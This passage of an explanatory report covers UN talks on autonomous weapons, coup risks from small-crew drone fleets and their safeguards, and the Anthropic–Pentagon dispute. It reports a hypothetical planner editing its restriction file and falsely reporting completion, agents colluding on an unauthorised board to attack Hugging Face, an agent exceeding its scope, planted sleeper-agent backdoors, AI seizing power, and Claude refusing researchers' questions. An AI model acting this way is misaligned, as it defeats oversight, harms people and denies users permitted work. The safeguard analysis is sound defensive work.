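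Before the review conference of November 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a text with "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The text did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. The experts' drafts of 2024 and 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American wording with the campaigners'. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

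Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). LB.ua also cites the Guardian as reporting that Russia dragged out the talks.

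The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law applies, and a new treaty would not bind states that did not join it. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law's general duties let each government decide how much human control is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) made a similar complaint about the US directive, calling it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

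The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to do this and may recommend a binding protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

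The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, called the result a missed opportunity. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The ICRC also pointed out that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. That committee decides by majority vote, so it could approve a text that would have failed in Geneva.

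The ICRC's proposed ban could affect fleets differently depending on whether states applied the word "unpredictable" to a group of robots or only to single weapons. If they applied it to the group, an armed fleet whose reallocations nobody could foresee might be illegal even if each robot had passed its own tests. Otherwise, the same fleet might be allowed.

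## Limiting who or what can command the whole fleet

A commander can use a fleet unlawfully even if it has passed every test and legal review. Human armies offer some protection because a commander needs many people to cooperate. Software that lets a few people direct thousands of armed robots would remove much of that protection. The survey fleet is unarmed and too small to threaten anyone, but it can show how some of the safeguards work.

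### Why misusing an army takes many people

In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Members of the unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without such cooperation, even in an established democracy. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's help.

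The argument rests on five premises:

1. A leader who wants to use an army unlawfully needs many people to carry out the orders.
2. Some of them may refuse, stall or warn others, and the leader can't be sure in advance how many will.
3. A robot obeys any order with valid credentials unless its designers have built it to refuse some.
4. A few people can direct a very large fleet.
5. The fleet is strong enough to succeed without human troops, or to keep them from intervening.

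Suppose an order needs 100 officers to cooperate, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.6%. If the order needs only three people, the chance is 86%. Real refusals aren't independent, because officers watch what the others do, and a leader can often replace one who refuses. The example therefore exaggerates the protection a large army gives, but a leader who needs only three people can also choose them more carefully.

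In the OFFSET exercise, one operator sent out every available vehicle with nine commands, which supports the fourth premise. A leader who intends to abuse a fleet may also need fewer people than a lawful commander. In the earlier calculation, 100 robots needed four supervisors because someone had to judge the robots' requests. A leader who doesn't care whom the robots harm can skip those judgements and use only one supervisor.

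The fifth premise is currently the weakest, because the coordinated fleets documented in combat are far too small to hold a capital city. A fleet wouldn't have to defeat every other unit, though, since coups have succeeded with a small part of an army while the rest stayed in barracks.

### A lawful leader, a hidden loyalty and a stolen command system

A president or general who lawfully commands a fleet might order it to act against political opponents. The credentials would be valid and the software would work as designed, so neither an intrusion alarm nor a code audit would find anything wrong. Davidson and his co-authors warn that leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Amodei notes that democracies have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, but that tools needing very few operators could bypass those safeguards. The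 order's legality might also be disputed when the leader gives it, which would make refusal harder to justify.

A hidden loyalty is a secret instruction in the software to obey a particular person or group when some condition is met. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Testing alone is unlikely to reveal such an instruction. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit code, a computer that tried a million codes a second would need more than 500,000 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities.

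Engineers can search ordinary program code for a hidden instruction, but a neural network has no readable list of instructions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it, so the result is not evidence that any military model has a hidden loyalty.

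Someone with no right to command could also seize the command system by stealing its keys, occupying a headquarters or hacking in from outside. Robots check only the credentials, so they would not notice, as human troops might, that a stranger was giving the orders. A fleet with one central planner is the most exposed, because in a hierarchy with separate keys the intruder would have to take several command posts. Headquarters staff may notice a seizure quickly, and could then stop the robots if a stop device were kept elsewhere.

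### How much protection remains as fleets grow

The Pentagon plans to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027 and to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October of that year. If soldiers fly each drone by hand, the human check remains. Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team had about 13 robots per person, and at that ratio 200,000 drones would need roughly 15,000 people. If one operator could direct 174 drones, as that team's operator did with its robots, the fleet would need about 1,150 operators, not counting support staff. The orchestrator software, which is still unfinished, therefore matters more to this argument than the number of drones.

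Robots still need maintenance, supplies and communications, so the people who provide these can sometimes stop a fleet. If the drones' batteries last 20 minutes, as in the earlier example, ground crews could stop most of a fleet within half an hour by refusing to work. But they would have to know that something was wrong, and changing a battery looks the same whatever the mission. One-way attack drones need no second battery, so a stock of them, already charged and loaded into launchers, could carry out one large attack after the crews had gone home. Cutting the fleet's communications might not stop it either, if the drones are programmed to continue their mission when they lose contact.

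This objection is stronger against a leader who needs to hold power for months. Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, who said in September 2026 that drone technology sometimes becomes outdated before its purchase is complete. A fleet that lost its engineers and suppliers would soon fall behind. But a coup might take only a weekend, and the planned purchases would provide large stocks well before anyone had automated maintenance.

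Another objection is that no one officer would control all the robots, because the services and the regional commands would share them. Sharing them protects well against a single disloyal general, but less well against a president, who commands all the services, and not at all against a hidden loyalty in shared software. The memorandum Ryan summarises also gives the new command its own manpower, budget and career paths. Specialists in one organisation might develop professional standards that make them readier to refuse an unlawful order, but their careers would also depend on one headquarters. Since the command doesn't exist yet, the department can still decide to keep the services' keys and software separate.

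Human soldiers also obey unlawful orders, so replacing them with robots may remove less protection than people who make this argument assume. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership replaced him, and his army went in under other officers. A robot with a well-designed rule against such an order might have been harder to replace than the general. However, Xu's superiors could not have known beforehand that only a few officers would refuse, and that uncertainty can deter a leader from giving the order. A leader would have no such doubt about robots without a refusal rule. Engineers would have to write and test such a rule before October 2027 for the first fleets under the new command to have it.

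### When the planning AI exceeds its authority

A fleet could also do something no person ordered. Suppose R3 breaks down, and the only way to photograph all three survey sites by 18:00 is for R1 to cross the river, which the commander has forbidden. A planner that only solves the assignment table will report that the mission is impossible. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and send messages to reach a goal, might edit the file that sets this restriction or take a robot from another unit, and could then report that it had finished on time. Safeguards that rely on people refusing unlawful orders would not help, because no person would have received such an order.

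Two cases from 2026 make this a realistic concern for software agents. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

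Neither case involved robots. A software agent can make thousands of attempts using few resources, while each attempt by a drone takes flight time and battery power. METR also thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, so it isn't evidence that AI systems seek military power. But if a language model plans a fleet's missions, it is also a software agent, and the drones' batteries don't limit what it can do inside the command system.

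The Hugging Face incident is therefore a good reason to test whether supposedly separate planners can communicate. It also suggests that several copies of one model shouldn't count as independent checks on each other. The Astra case is more encouraging, because tests caught the problem before the planned release. A model in military service would need such tests after every update. The planner's credentials should let it assign tasks but not change limits or add robots.

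An AI that exceeds its authority and a person who attempts a coup could make each other more dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power must trust it, and can't easily use people to control it as well. An attempted coup would then make it easier for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from its user's, to take power for itself. The commenter grants that if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked, this would be some evidence that they follow instructions. But a would-be dictator would have to trust the systems before seeing that evidence, and so has a selfish reason to leave some human checks in place.

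### What each safeguard costs

The delays in this table are rough estimates, since no armed force has published measurements for a large fleet.

| Safeguard | Main protection | Delay | Vulnerability it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Against misuse by one leader | Minutes for each order that needs it | An enemy can paralyse the fleet by cutting off the approvers |
| Separate command keys for parts of the fleet | Against seizure of one headquarters | Minutes to hours when the parts must act together | There are more keys to steal or lose |
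| Limit on robots per commander | Against misuse by subordinate commanders | Time to coordinate large missions | Commanders may misunderstand who controls what |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Against a lawful leader or an intruder | Almost none, unless a person must correct a mistaken refusal | An enemy can trick robots into refusing lawful orders |
| Independent code audit | Against hidden loyalties | Weeks or months for a major version | Urgent repairs wait, and the auditors' copies may leak |
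| Legislative oversight | Against gradual concentration of power | Months, so it is little help during a coup | More people learn military secrets |

Approval by several people doesn't have to make a fleet less available. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering in time and a 5% chance of approving a particular unlawful order, independently of the others:

| Rule | Lawful order approved in time | Unlawful order approved |
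|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 5% |
| Any two of three must approve | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 0.01% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single approver on both measures. But if a president can dismiss the approvers and appoint loyal ones, their decisions are no longer independent, and the figures in the last column are of little use. At least one approver should therefore answer to another institution, such as a court or the legislature, even though that person may take longer to reach.

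The robots must check the approvals, or whoever controls the planner can skip them. Cryptographers can split a key so that any two of three officers can use it together. In a simplified version, the key is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. For the line y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and each officer receives one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two officers can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one officer can't, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. Some can sign an order without putting the whole key together on one machine, where an intruder could copy it.

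Requiring several approvals for every order would recreate the queues described earlier. In the survey, the planner alone could move S2 from R1 to R2, while crossing the river would require permission from two officers. Any one officer should be able to stop the fleet, although this lets a single disloyal officer halt a lawful mission.

A limit of 500 robots per commander would mean that 400 commanders had to cooperate before anyone could use all 200,000 drones. Five hundred armed drones in a capital could still be enough for a coup, so the limit should probably be lower there. The limit would be useless if a general could bypass the commanders and order their robots directly. The confusion that OFFSET's two commanders had near their shared boundary would be more dangerous with armed fleets.

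Rules that make robots refuse certain orders work best when they are narrow. Programming a robot to refuse unlawful orders is hard because whether an order is lawful often depends on facts and intentions that the robot can't determine. It is much easier to program an armed robot to refuse to operate inside its own country unless a court has also signed the order, because the robot only has to check its position and the signature. An enemy could still exploit this rule by sending false position signals that make a fleet abroad refuse to operate because it appears to be at home.

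Auditors looking for hidden loyalties must examine the program that the robots actually run, since someone could change it after the audit. For neural networks, they also need to know who could alter the training data. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such audits and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers limits how many robots one hidden loyalty can affect, but the different software requires extra testing.

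Legislators act too slowly to stop an unlawful order, but they can withhold money and write the other safeguards into law. This is one reason it matters whether Congress creates the Autonomous Warfare Command by statute. If the defence secretary builds it by delegating existing powers, a later secretary acting alone may be able to remove any safeguards. Amodei also suggests more direct and immediate oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

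### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies military software can also refuse some uses of it. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected Hegseth's request to remove limits on the use of its Claude models, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, barring its products from the department's contracts.

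Amodei's essay supports supplying AI to democracies' armed forces and accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate defensive uses. He opposes rushing them into service without safeguards, partly because a handful of people could control them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his general rule is to use AI for national defence except in ways that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

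The Pentagon mainly argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refused tasks.

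Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions in a CNBC appearance on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His remarks were reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battlefield management could cover an orchestrator, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported proposal to help coordinate drones in the Pentagon's competition. The contract would be better evidence of the restrictions than either side's summary.

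The courts have reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

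The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Whoever controls training and updates could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model, so the department has good reason to check any supplier's access. But the evidence in this case concerned refusals and contract terms, and Judge Lin found no bad motive on Anthropic's part.

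The ruling also affects refusal as a safeguard, because the Pentagon can now argue that a supplier's built-in rule against certain orders makes the product a security risk. The case against letting companies set such limits is serious, since voters can't remove a company's managers and soldiers need to know what their equipment will do. Narrow refusal rules set by law and tested before deployment would address both concerns better than a supplier's terms of use. A single supplier's refusal is also a weak check because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

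Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November because it saw no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

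The exclusion stands unless Anthropic wins. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, but Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC, saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities, or for the uses that Anthropic refuses.
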